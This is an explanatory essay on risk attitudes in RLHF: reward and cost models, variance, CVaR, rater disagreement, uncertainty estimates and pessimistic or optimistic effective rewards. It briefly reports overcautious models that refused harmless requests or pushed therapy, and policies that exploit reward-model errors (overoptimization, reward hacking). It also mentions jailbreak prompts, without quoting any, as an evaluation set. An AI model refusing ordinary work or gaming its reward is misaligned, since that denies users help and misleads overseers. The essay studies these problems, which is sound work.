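# Seeking variance in helpfulness while avoiding risk of harm: risk attitudes toward uncertain rewards in training language models

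## Training on rewards, and what a risk attitude is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. After its initial training on a very large body of text, a language model can only continue a passage plausibly, so it may answer a question and then add unrelated facts. RLHF suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a clear explanation or a good joke. It became widely known through ChatGPT. Today it is one part of "post-training", which follows the initial training and also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

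Standard RLHF trains a model to get the highest average score. Two models can have the same average even if one gives consistently middling answers and the other mixes excellent answers with poor ones. Choosing between them requires a risk attitude, a concept that economists and philosophers first developed for gambles.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the response's quality. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring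 responses more likely. During this last step the language model is called the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

Comparisons contain no numbers, so the scores have to come from an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depend only on the gap between their scores:

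P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, y) is the score of response y to that prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding 100 to all of them would change no prediction. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model of this kind also doesn't show how reliable a particular score is.

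Training then looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E stands for an average over prompts x, which developers draw from a training set, and responses y, which they draw from the policy itself. The reference policy π₀ is the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. The developers choose the coefficient β, which is zero or larger. The whole second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference.

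For a single prompt, the divergence is the sum over all responses of

π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

and the penalty uses its average over prompts. Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that keeps those odds has a divergence of zero. If it moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

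π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

so it takes the starting model's habits and tilts them towards high scores. With the same two responses, and scores one point apart, a β of 2 gives the better response a probability of 62%. A β of 0.25 gives it 98%.

Holding the policy back guards against overoptimization, which is training so hard on a learned score that the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. This happens because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and strong training finds the responses that the model wrongly scores high. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty to counter it, though the penalty's strength varies widely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient at 0.001. Their KL divergences typically stayed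 below 100, which kept the penalty under a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Another remedy is pessimistic scoring, which lowers a response's score where the reward model is unsure.

### Why harm often gets a score of its own

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected two separate sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response.

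The two judgements often conflict. A refusal is almost always safe but usually no help, while a model that complies with every request will eventually help someone who means harm. The conflict is strong enough that scoring models trained mainly on one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other.

Bai and colleagues dealt with this by training one model on the pooled comparisons. The alternative is to train two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives more harmful responses higher scores. Pooling loses information, because a middling score could belong to a weak but harmless answer or to an excellent one with a dangerous paragraph in it. With two scores, developers can tell these answers apart and treat each score differently, for instance through constrained training, which maximises reward while keeping cost under a set limit.

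Separate scores are also what make it possible to hold one risk attitude towards helpfulness and another towards harm.

### Risk attitudes in one pair of gambles

Suppose gamble A gives a score of 5 for certain, gamble B gives 0 or 10 on the toss of a fair coin, and higher scores are better. Both gambles have a mean of 5. A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between them, a risk-averse chooser takes A, and a risk-seeking chooser takes B. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, uses an even bet between winning and losing £5,000. A risk-averse person would turn it down even if the prize were slightly bigger, and a risk-seeking person would accept it even if the prize were slightly smaller.

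The standard training objective is risk-neutral in this sense. A policy whose responses always score 5 earns the same expected reward as one whose responses score 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The KL penalty may favour one of the two policies, but it doesn't depend on the scores. Developers are also risk-neutral about their own uncertainty if they train on the mean score of 5 for a single response whose true score might be 0 or 10.

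Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, represents the other two attitudes with a curved utility function u. The chooser converts each score s into a utility u(s) and maximises average utility.

With a concave curve, such as the square root, each extra point adds less utility than the one before. Gamble A then has a utility of √5, or 2.24, and gamble B has the average of √0 and √10, or 1.58. The chooser takes A because going from 5 to 10 adds only 0.93 of utility, while going from 5 to 0 removes 2.24. To this chooser, gamble B is worth the same as a guaranteed 2.5 points.

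With a convex curve, each extra point adds more utility than the one before. If utility is the square of the score, A has a utility of 25, and B has an average utility of 50, halfway between 0 and 100. The chooser takes B, and would choose it even over a certain score of 7. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, spreading outcomes around a fixed mean never raises average utility on a concave curve and never lowers it on a convex one.

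Stefánsson recounts that in 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people gamble in casinos and insure their houses. They proposed a utility curve for money that is convex where small sums are at stake and concave where large ones are. So the idea that one person can have mixed attitudes to risk is old in economics, although Friedman and Savage applied it to a single good, money.

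Squaring a reward makes a chooser risk-seeking, but squaring a cost makes it risk-averse. Suppose developers score harm as a cost, square it and minimise the average. A certain cost of 5 becomes 25, while a coin toss between 0 and 10 averages 50, so training favours the certain 5. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, but remarked that there was no good reason to do so and suggested that a heavier penalty on bad behaviour might improve the model's worst outputs. On a scale where higher is better, such a penalty is a concave utility, which is also risk-averse.

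An agent can also be risk-averse when its utility is linear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. The first has a concave utility for coffee because they cannot tolerate a second cup. The second has a linear utility because they would enjoy every cup equally, but they care more about the guaranteed minimum than about the chance of extra.

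The second drinker gives more weight to what happens in the worse cases. Philosophers have formalised this too, by valuing a gamble as its worst outcome plus each improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. For gamble B, the worst outcome is 0 and the improvement is 10 points with a probability of one half. A weight of one half gives the ordinary mean of 5. A cautious chooser might square the probability to get a weight of one quarter, which gives 2.5. The square-root chooser gave the gamble the same value, but for a different reason.

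Developers who bend the scale can apply the curve to each score separately and leave the rest of the training procedure unchanged. They must first decide where zero lies on the scale, because Bradley–Terry scores do not define it. Giving more weight to the worse cases takes more work, because the weight of a response depends on how it ranks among all the others the policy might have written.

### Quantile, variance and CVaR

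A rule that turns a whole distribution of outcomes into one number is a risk measure. The mean is the simplest. To see what others add, take ten equally likely responses from an erratic policy, with these harm scores:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6

Their mean is 1. Compare a steady policy whose responses all have a harm score of exactly 1.

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. The mean here is 1, so the six zeros contribute 1 each, the two ones contribute nothing, the 2 contributes 1 and the 6 contributes 25. The total is 32, and dividing by ten gives a variance of 3.2. Distances above and below the mean count equally, so an unusually harmless answer raises the variance as much as an equally unusual harmful one.

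The 80% *quantile* is the smallest value that at least 80% of cases do not exceed. Eight of the ten responses score 1 or less, and only six score below 1, so the 80% quantile is 1. The 90% quantile is 2.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. The worst 20% here are the scores 2 and 6, which average 4. If the fraction cuts through a case, only part of that case counts. The worst 15% consists of the 2 and half of the 6, which gives (2 + 3) / 1.5, or about 3.3. At 100%, CVaR is the mean, and as the fraction shrinks, it approaches the worst outcome.

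| Harm score | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 3.2 |
| 80% quantile | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1 | 4 |

The two policies have the same mean and the same 80% quantile. If the worst score were 60 instead of 6, the 80% quantile would still be 1, but CVaR would rise from 4 to 31. This sensitivity to the worst scores makes CVaR attractive when harm is rare and severe.

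The same ten numbers could instead be helpfulness scores. The best fifth of the erratic policy's answers would then average 4, while the steady policy would never score above 1. Someone who wants one striking idea and can ignore nine weak ones would choose the erratic policy.

### Dull answers and dangerous answers

The question is whether training should take a split attitude to risk. The same training run would be risk-seeking about helpfulness, favouring high-variance answers where people want creativity, and strictly risk-averse about harm.

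The question arises because a dull answer and a dangerous answer are different kinds of failure. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies responded to any sign of displeasure from a user by recommending therapy or professional help, which they attributed to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Lambert gives the example of chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. He blames the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings more than RLHF. Failures like these waste time and drive users away, but a user can rephrase the request or ask again. With best-of-k, which draws k responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, weak drafts waste little besides computing, and most of the value comes from the upper tail.

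A dangerous answer does not average out in this way. If a model gives one person working instructions for a weapon, that person still has them even if the model refuses the next ninety-nine people. The worst cases matter most here, and an average can hide them.

Wide variance in quality is useful when someone asks for twenty slogans, but not when someone asks for the right dose of a medicine. The split attitude also has two problems. The helpfulness and harm scores are both learned, so a policy that seeks extreme helpfulness scores may mostly find the reward model's mistakes. And each response receives both scores, so taking a risk on helpfulness can mean risking harm too.

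## Finding out which kind of uncertainty is present

A response's score can vary for three reasons, and "seek variance" means something different for each. Two example prompts help tell them apart. One asks for the opening line of a ghost story set in a launderette, and the other asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms.

*Outcome spread* is variation in the true quality or harm of the responses that a policy produces. Twenty opening lines from one policy might include eighteen ordinary ones, a bad one and a superb one. Seeking this spread means training the policy to produce riskier responses, which helps if somebody reads all twenty lines and keeps the best. Twenty answers about the dose might include eighteen correct ones and two that are dangerously high, but the parent will probably read only one.

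*Model uncertainty* means not knowing the true score of a given response. Suppose the policy writes the opening line in the style of a washing-machine manual, and nothing in the reward model's training data resembles it. The line might deserve a 2 or a 9, and more comparisons of similar lines would narrow the range. Rewarding this kind of variance pushes the policy towards the responses that the data covers worst. That is a sensible way to choose responses for labelling, but without new labels, the result depends on the reward model's errors happening to turn out well. For the medical prompt, the policy would be pushed towards unusual advice that no rater has checked.

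*Rater disagreement* arises because people, or the criteria they work from, differ. For example, half the raters might love a deadpan line about a lost sock while the other half find it silly. Asking more raters measures the split more exactly but doesn't remove it. Seeking disagreement produces divisive lines, which may suit a user who wants something with character. When a parent asks about a dose, raters may disagree about whether to state a number or send the parent to a pharmacist, and seeking disagreement favours answers that some of them consider unsafe.

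How much responses differ in wording does not show how much they differ in helpfulness or harm, so developers have to score them to find out. Twenty paraphrases of one decent opening line may have almost no phrases in common and all deserve a 5, so picking the best of them gains nothing. A training bonus for unusual phrasing can therefore leave quality as uniform as before. Two answers about the dose may differ by only one character, 5 ml or 50 ml, and yet differ greatly in harm.

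### Disagreement between raters is common

Reward modelling usually treats disagreement between raters as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. With ties and slight preferences excluded, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

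They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44% in the two datasets. Taste accounted for 14% and 22%, for example when a user asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. Real disagreement also affected judgements of harm. In one of the datasets, 16% of the disagreements concerned safety. In one case, a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejected the premise while the other listed methods.

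Ordinary reward models fail to capture disagreement among raters. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested predicted a winner about as decisively when raters disagreed about a pair of responses as when they agreed. Training on every individual label, instead of the majority's choice, did not fix this.

### Ordinary training as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a theorem about what a reward model learns when its raters disagree. The paper uses *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or mood, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one.

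Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons in which raters pick option a over option b, across all hidden contexts. The Borda count of a, which takes its name from a voting rule, is its average share against all the options:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ p(a, b)

The sum runs over all n options, and an option scores one half against itself. By the theorem, Bradley–Terry training ranks a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any score. This is because, at the best fit, an option's predicted win rates have the same total as its win rates among raters. A higher score raises all of an option's predicted win rates, so the option with the larger total must have the higher score.

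In an example from the proof, ten raters have private scores for three opening lines, and developers learn only which of two lines each rater prefers.

| | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One rater | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean score | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Line A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.57. Line B wins 40% against A and 90% against C, so its count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.60. Training therefore ranks B first, although A has more than twice B's mean score and wins a majority of comparisons with each rival. Standard training is risk-neutral about the scores it receives, but those scores can already reward or penalize disagreement. Here they penalize A, the divisive line, which a developer who wanted striking answers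 would have hoped to keep.

The same effect can hide harm. If nine raters find a medical answer slightly more useful than the alternative and the tenth, a doctor, recognises that it contains a lethal dose, the answer still wins 90% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that when scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, the Borda count gives extreme judgements less weight than the mean does. They add that this may be good or bad, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean and the problem disappears.

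Collecting more comparisons does not, in general, reveal which option has the higher mean value. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone. Option b might be worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, or it might be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Its mean value is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but raters choose it over a half the time in both. To tell the cases apart, developers need some measure of how strongly raters feel, such as numerical ratings.

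### Learning a distribution for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model returns a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes a normal distribution. Its probability that raters prefer a to b is

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a standardised gap into a probability. If the means are one point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it gives 64%. When raters contradict one another about a response, a larger σ therefore fits their choices better. The other version drops the bell shape and spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

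The method models hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so its distributions would stay wide even with unlimited comparisons. Their width measures disagreement among raters, including disagreement caused by developers mixing two criteria.

To test it, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. The helpfulness prompts differed so much from the harmlessness prompts that a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned reward models on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which users design to trick a model into harmful answers. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the harmful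 response scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with raters on ordinary requests.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
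| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-value, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse rows score each response by the 1% quantile of its distribution, which is about μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 then scores −1.5. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

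The improvement came from risk aversion, because the same distributions did worse than standard training when scored by their means. The harmful response scored higher in 47 pairs with standard training, and in 38 and 25 pairs with the two risk-averse scoring methods. These counts are small, and the experiment tested reward models without training a policy on them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores the responses explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean-and-variance version scored 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture of the two. Developers can take a drop like this as a sign that their data combines different criteria, even if nobody recorded which criterion each rater used.

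Judging answers by a low quantile of a score that combines helpfulness and harm is a poor way to accept uncertainty about helpfulness while avoiding risk of harm, because a joke that half the raters dislike can lose as many points as a harmful answer. Developers can avoid this by scoring helpfulness and harm separately, if they know which criterion each label reflects.

Natural disagreement has also proved harder to detect than the mixture in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues retested the 2023 mean-and-variance method on their two datasets, measuring how often a reward model gives a divisive pair a higher disagreement score than a pair on which raters agree. Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored 46% and 48%. The mean-and-variance method scored 55% and 57%, but its accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 66% and 68% to 53% and 57%. Their own version, which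 also learns from ties and from how strong a preference was, restored that accuracy and scored 62% and 58% at detecting disagreement. A classifier that predicts the full set of ratings from 1 to 5 scored 65% on the one dataset that has such ratings. Even the best of these detectors is too weak to be the only basis for choosing which prompts should get divisive answers.

### Four ways to measure uncertainty

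*Ensembles* are the most common way to estimate model uncertainty. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points, then use the average of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as a measure of doubt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) illustrates why this works, since its ten reward models shared the same data and settings but still gave the same response different scores. Training full copies takes a lot of compute, so a lighter version keeps one language model fixed and trains many small networks on top of it.

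Because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, two members of an ensemble can agree on every comparison and still appear to disagree wildly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes a fix, an extra training term that pulls each member's scores towards zero. It also gives a formula that separates doubt from disagreement:

total variance = variance of the members' predictions + average of p(1 − p)

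Here p is a member's predicted probability that raters prefer the first of two responses. Suppose both members of a two-model ensemble predict 50% for a pair of opening lines. The total variance is 0.25, and all of it is in the second term, which represents an evenly divided public. For two answers about the dose, one member predicts 10% and the other 90%. The total is again 0.25, but 0.16 of it is model uncertainty, which more data could remove. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

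Ensembles can still miss mistakes that all their members share. Members that start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons may all overrate confident medical prose, and their agreement would then be mistaken for certainty.

A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one reward model. The language model turns each response into a list of numerical features, z, and the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The method keeps a distribution over plausible weights rather than a single set. The standard deviation of the score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H records how much evidence the training comparisons supply about each feature. For example, suppose there are two features, and H holds 100 units of evidence about the first and 4 about the second. A response that has only the first feature, with a value of 1, has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1.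 A response that has only the second, also with a value of 1, has a standard deviation of 1/√4, or 0.5. This is again model uncertainty, but it covers only the last layer. If the language model assigns nearly the same features to a response with the wrong dose and one with the right dose, the formula cannot reveal the problem.

*Quantile regression* aims at variation that remains however much data there is. It learns from numerical ratings, and for the τ quantile it penalises an estimate q of a rating y by

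τ · (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y is below q

For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each point an estimate is too low and 0.1 for each point it is too high. Suppose half the raters give the lost-sock line a 2 and half give it a 9. The average loss is 0.35 for an estimate of 9 and 3.15 for an estimate of 2, so training produces an estimate of 9. For the 10% quantile, it produces an estimate of 2. Ordinary regression would give 5.5, a score that no rater chose.

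In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) fitted such quantiles separately for attributes like helpfulness and harmlessness, and stated that the method models inherent variation, not lack of knowledge. The estimates therefore reflect disagreement between raters and any carelessness in their ratings, and they can be narrow and wrong for an unfamiliar response.

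*Conformal intervals* add a margin of error to any model's scores. They are common for language-model judges that rate responses from 1 to 5. Developers set aside some responses that people have rated and measure how far the judge's score is from each human rating. If they have 99 of these errors and aim for intervals that contain 90% of human ratings, they use the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 1.2 points, each new score gets an interval of plus or minus 1.2.

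The interval then contains the human rating at least 90% of the time on average, however the errors are distributed. The guarantee requires the new cases to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would not change their statistical pattern. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because the policy keeps shifting towards responses that score unusually high.

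*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine conformal methods, several of which adjust the interval's width to the response. With GPT-4o mini judging the coherence of summaries, one method's intervals contained the human rating 93% of the time but averaged 2.9 points wide on a scale four points long. On a reasoning dataset with about 200 examples, the same method reached 97% with a width of 3.8 points, which made the intervals almost uninformative. Another method cut the width to 1.9 points but covered only 69% of the ratings. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several judges working together.

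A conformal interval reflects the judge's total error against human ratings and does not separate the sources of that error. It can be wide because the judge is poor or because the raters are inconsistent. The coverage guarantee also applies to all questions taken together, not to each topic, so intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time overall may miss it far more often on questions about doses.

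None of the four methods measures outcome spread. To measure it, developers have to draw many responses to the same prompt and compare their scores, preferably scores from people. They can combine methods to cover the other kinds of uncertainty. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) estimates model uncertainty from an ensemble and rater disagreement from the variation between annotators, then uses both to discount the reward.

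### Accuracy and calibration in the RewardUQ comparison

An estimate of uncertainty is only useful if it matches how often the reward model is wrong. Predictions are *calibrated* if, for example, raters choose the first response in about 80% of the comparisons where the model gives it an 80% chance of winning. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping similar predictions and averaging the gaps between each group's average prediction and the actual frequency. If every prediction were 80% and only 70% came true, the error would be 0.1.

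Good calibration alone does not show that a reward model's uncertainty estimates are useful. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated if the test includes every pair in both orders, and score intervals that are wide enough will always contain the true score. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts confident predictions, in which the score intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Its ranking rewards methods for correct confident predictions and penalises them for wrong ones.

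The study compared two kinds of ensemble with a Bayesian last layer and with dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. It used models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained on three preference datasets. The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind an ensemble of small networks on one dataset.

The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a language model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs gave better results than starting from a general-purpose one. The difference was largest for the Bayesian layer and the small networks, which leave the language model unchanged and depend on its features. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so some of the weak results for uncertainty estimates may reflect that choice.

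Calibration differed less between methods, with expected calibration error mostly below 0.1 for all of them. Most of the small models' predictions were close to 50%, and those further away were slightly overconfident. Gains in the ranking shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The small-network ensemble's intervals were also much less reliable at 32 billion parameters.

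*RewardUQ* has two limits that matter for a split attitude. It assumes that each response has one true score and treats all disagreement between raters as chance, so its intervals describe only model uncertainty. It also tested reward models on a fixed benchmark, without training a policy against them. Reward models that are well calibrated on the benchmark may be poorly calibrated on the odd responses a policy produces when optimized for high scores.

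### Agents that act over many steps

A chat response can count as a single action with a single score. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many actions, so its performance is measured by the *return*, the total reward over the whole task. Later rewards often count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a *critic* estimates the average return after an action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, usually as a set of quantiles. It fits them with the lopsided loss from quantile regression, but because the final return is not yet known, the target is the reward just received plus γ times an estimated return from the next step.

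Suppose a critic estimates a 25% quantile of 5 and a 75% quantile of 8 for an action. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where the critic's two estimates are 3 and 9. With γ equal to 1, the targets are 4 and 10. Each of the original estimates rises by τ for every target above it and falls by 1 − τ for every target below it.

- For the 25% quantile, the target of 4 pushes down by 0.75 and the target of 10 pushes up by 0.25. The average push is −0.25, so with a step size of 1 the estimate goes from 5 to 4.75.
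- For the 75% quantile, the pushes are −0.25 and +0.75. The average is +0.25, and the estimate goes from 8 to 8.25.

The distribution has become wider. A critic that learned only the mean would have moved its estimate from 6.5 towards 7 without recording the wider spread. Over many updates, each quantile estimate settles where a fraction τ of the targets lies below it. Developers can then choose actions using the lower quantiles if they want caution, or the upper ones if they want ambition.

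*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines such a critic with a reward model that is less certain when data is scarce. The reward model treats comparisons as votes. A sequence of actions that won 6 of 10 comparisons has the same win rate as one that won 60 of 100, but with no prior information, the uncertainty about its true rate is around 14 percentage points instead of 5. The critic draws its rewards from this model, so the spread in its returns reflects both the reward model's uncertainty and randomness in the environment and the policy.

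Xu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a course with an unpredictable region in the middle. They trained it once for its average return and once for its CVaR, the average return over its worst tenth of runs. Training for CVaR raised the average of the worst tenth from −2,635 to −2,215 but lowered the overall average from −1,768 to −1,896. They also fine-tuned two small language models and found fewer harmful answers than with ordinary RLHF, but that test used single responses, so it provides little evidence about long tasks.

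Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that learning a separate distribution for each step also has a weakness in long tasks. Suppose two groups of users disagree, and an agent's first action is worth 10 to the first group and 0 to the second. Its next action can either have the same values or be worth 0 to the first group and 10 to the second. Both options have the same distribution, an even split between 0 and 10, but one plan gives the groups totals of 20 and 0, while the other gives each group 10. Separate distributions can't distinguish these plans because they don't record which group assigned each value. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of reward functions, each of which can represent one group's preferences through the whole task.

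## Lowering or raising the reward where the reward model is unsure

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number for each response, so if the reward model returns a distribution of possible scores, developers have to reduce it to a single *effective reward* before training. A pessimistic effective reward is below the mean of the distribution, and an optimistic one is above it. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for each, in which the KL coefficient β sets the size of the adjustment.

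### The two formulas

For the pessimistic formula, imagine an adversary who can replace the developers' distribution of scores, p, with a worse one, Q. The adversary wants a low average score but pays β for every unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

minimum over Q of E_Q[ r ] + β · KL( Q ‖ p )

The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Low scores become more likely and high scores less likely. Putting this Q back into the total gives

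pessimistic reward = −β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where E is an average over the original distribution p.

The optimistic formula starts from the exact solution of the training objective, in which a response with a known score r gets a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). If the score is uncertain, developers can average that weight over the possible scores. The single score that would produce the same weight is

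optimistic reward = β · log E[ exp(r/β) ]

Hahami and colleagues justify the averaging with Bayes' rule. They treat the reference policy as a prior and exp(r/β) as the probability that a response succeeds, after shifting the scores so that the highest possible one is zero. The optimism depends on that assumption, since the ordinary objective is linear in the reward and developers who average it over their uncertainty get the mean score.

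If the scores follow a normal distribution, both formulas become simple:

effective reward = mean ± variance / (2β)

The minus sign is for pessimism and the plus sign is for optimism. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a β of 1, the adjusted reward is 1.5 under pessimism and 2.5 under optimism. With a β of 0.25, the values are 0 and 4. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a standard deviation of only 0.1 would move the reward by 5 points. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary for simplicity, but they note that the two can differ, so developers can use a weak KL penalty without extreme pessimism.

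The signs are reversed for a cost model, so a developer who is pessimistic about harm raises the uncertain cost, using β · log E[ exp(c/β) ] for a cost c.

### One ensemble, five rules

Developers were already using simpler rules to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three such rules: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

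Suppose ten reward models score two responses. Eight give response A a score of 2, and two give it −2. All ten give response B a score of 1. The table uses a β of 1, and the last column shows how often the trained policy would choose A if the reference policy gave each response a probability of 50%.

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic formula | 1.78 | 1 | 69% |
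| Average | 1.2 | 1 | 55% |
| Average minus half the variance | −0.08 | 1 | 25% |
| Pessimistic formula | −0.46 | 1 | 19% |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 | 5% |

The scores are the same in every row, so only the rule determines which response wins. In the pessimistic row, the adversary raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%. This lowers the average to −1.73, and adding the divergence penalty of 1.27 gives −0.46.

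Hahami and colleagues show that the three older rules are limits or approximations of the pessimistic formula. The result approaches the average as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the minimum as β falls to zero, because the adversary can change more. For normally distributed scores, the formula is exactly the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance. In the example, A has a pessimistic value of 1.06 at a β of 10 and still beats B, but it loses once β falls below about 7.

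The variance rule is inaccurate when β is small and the scores are not normally distributed. At a β of 0.25, it gives A a reward of −3.92, although none of the ten models scored A below −2. The exact formula gives −1.60. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the finer shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five models.

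### Why optimism selects errors

Training reinforces overrated responses as well as good ones, and the highest-scoring response is overrated more often when the scores are less certain.

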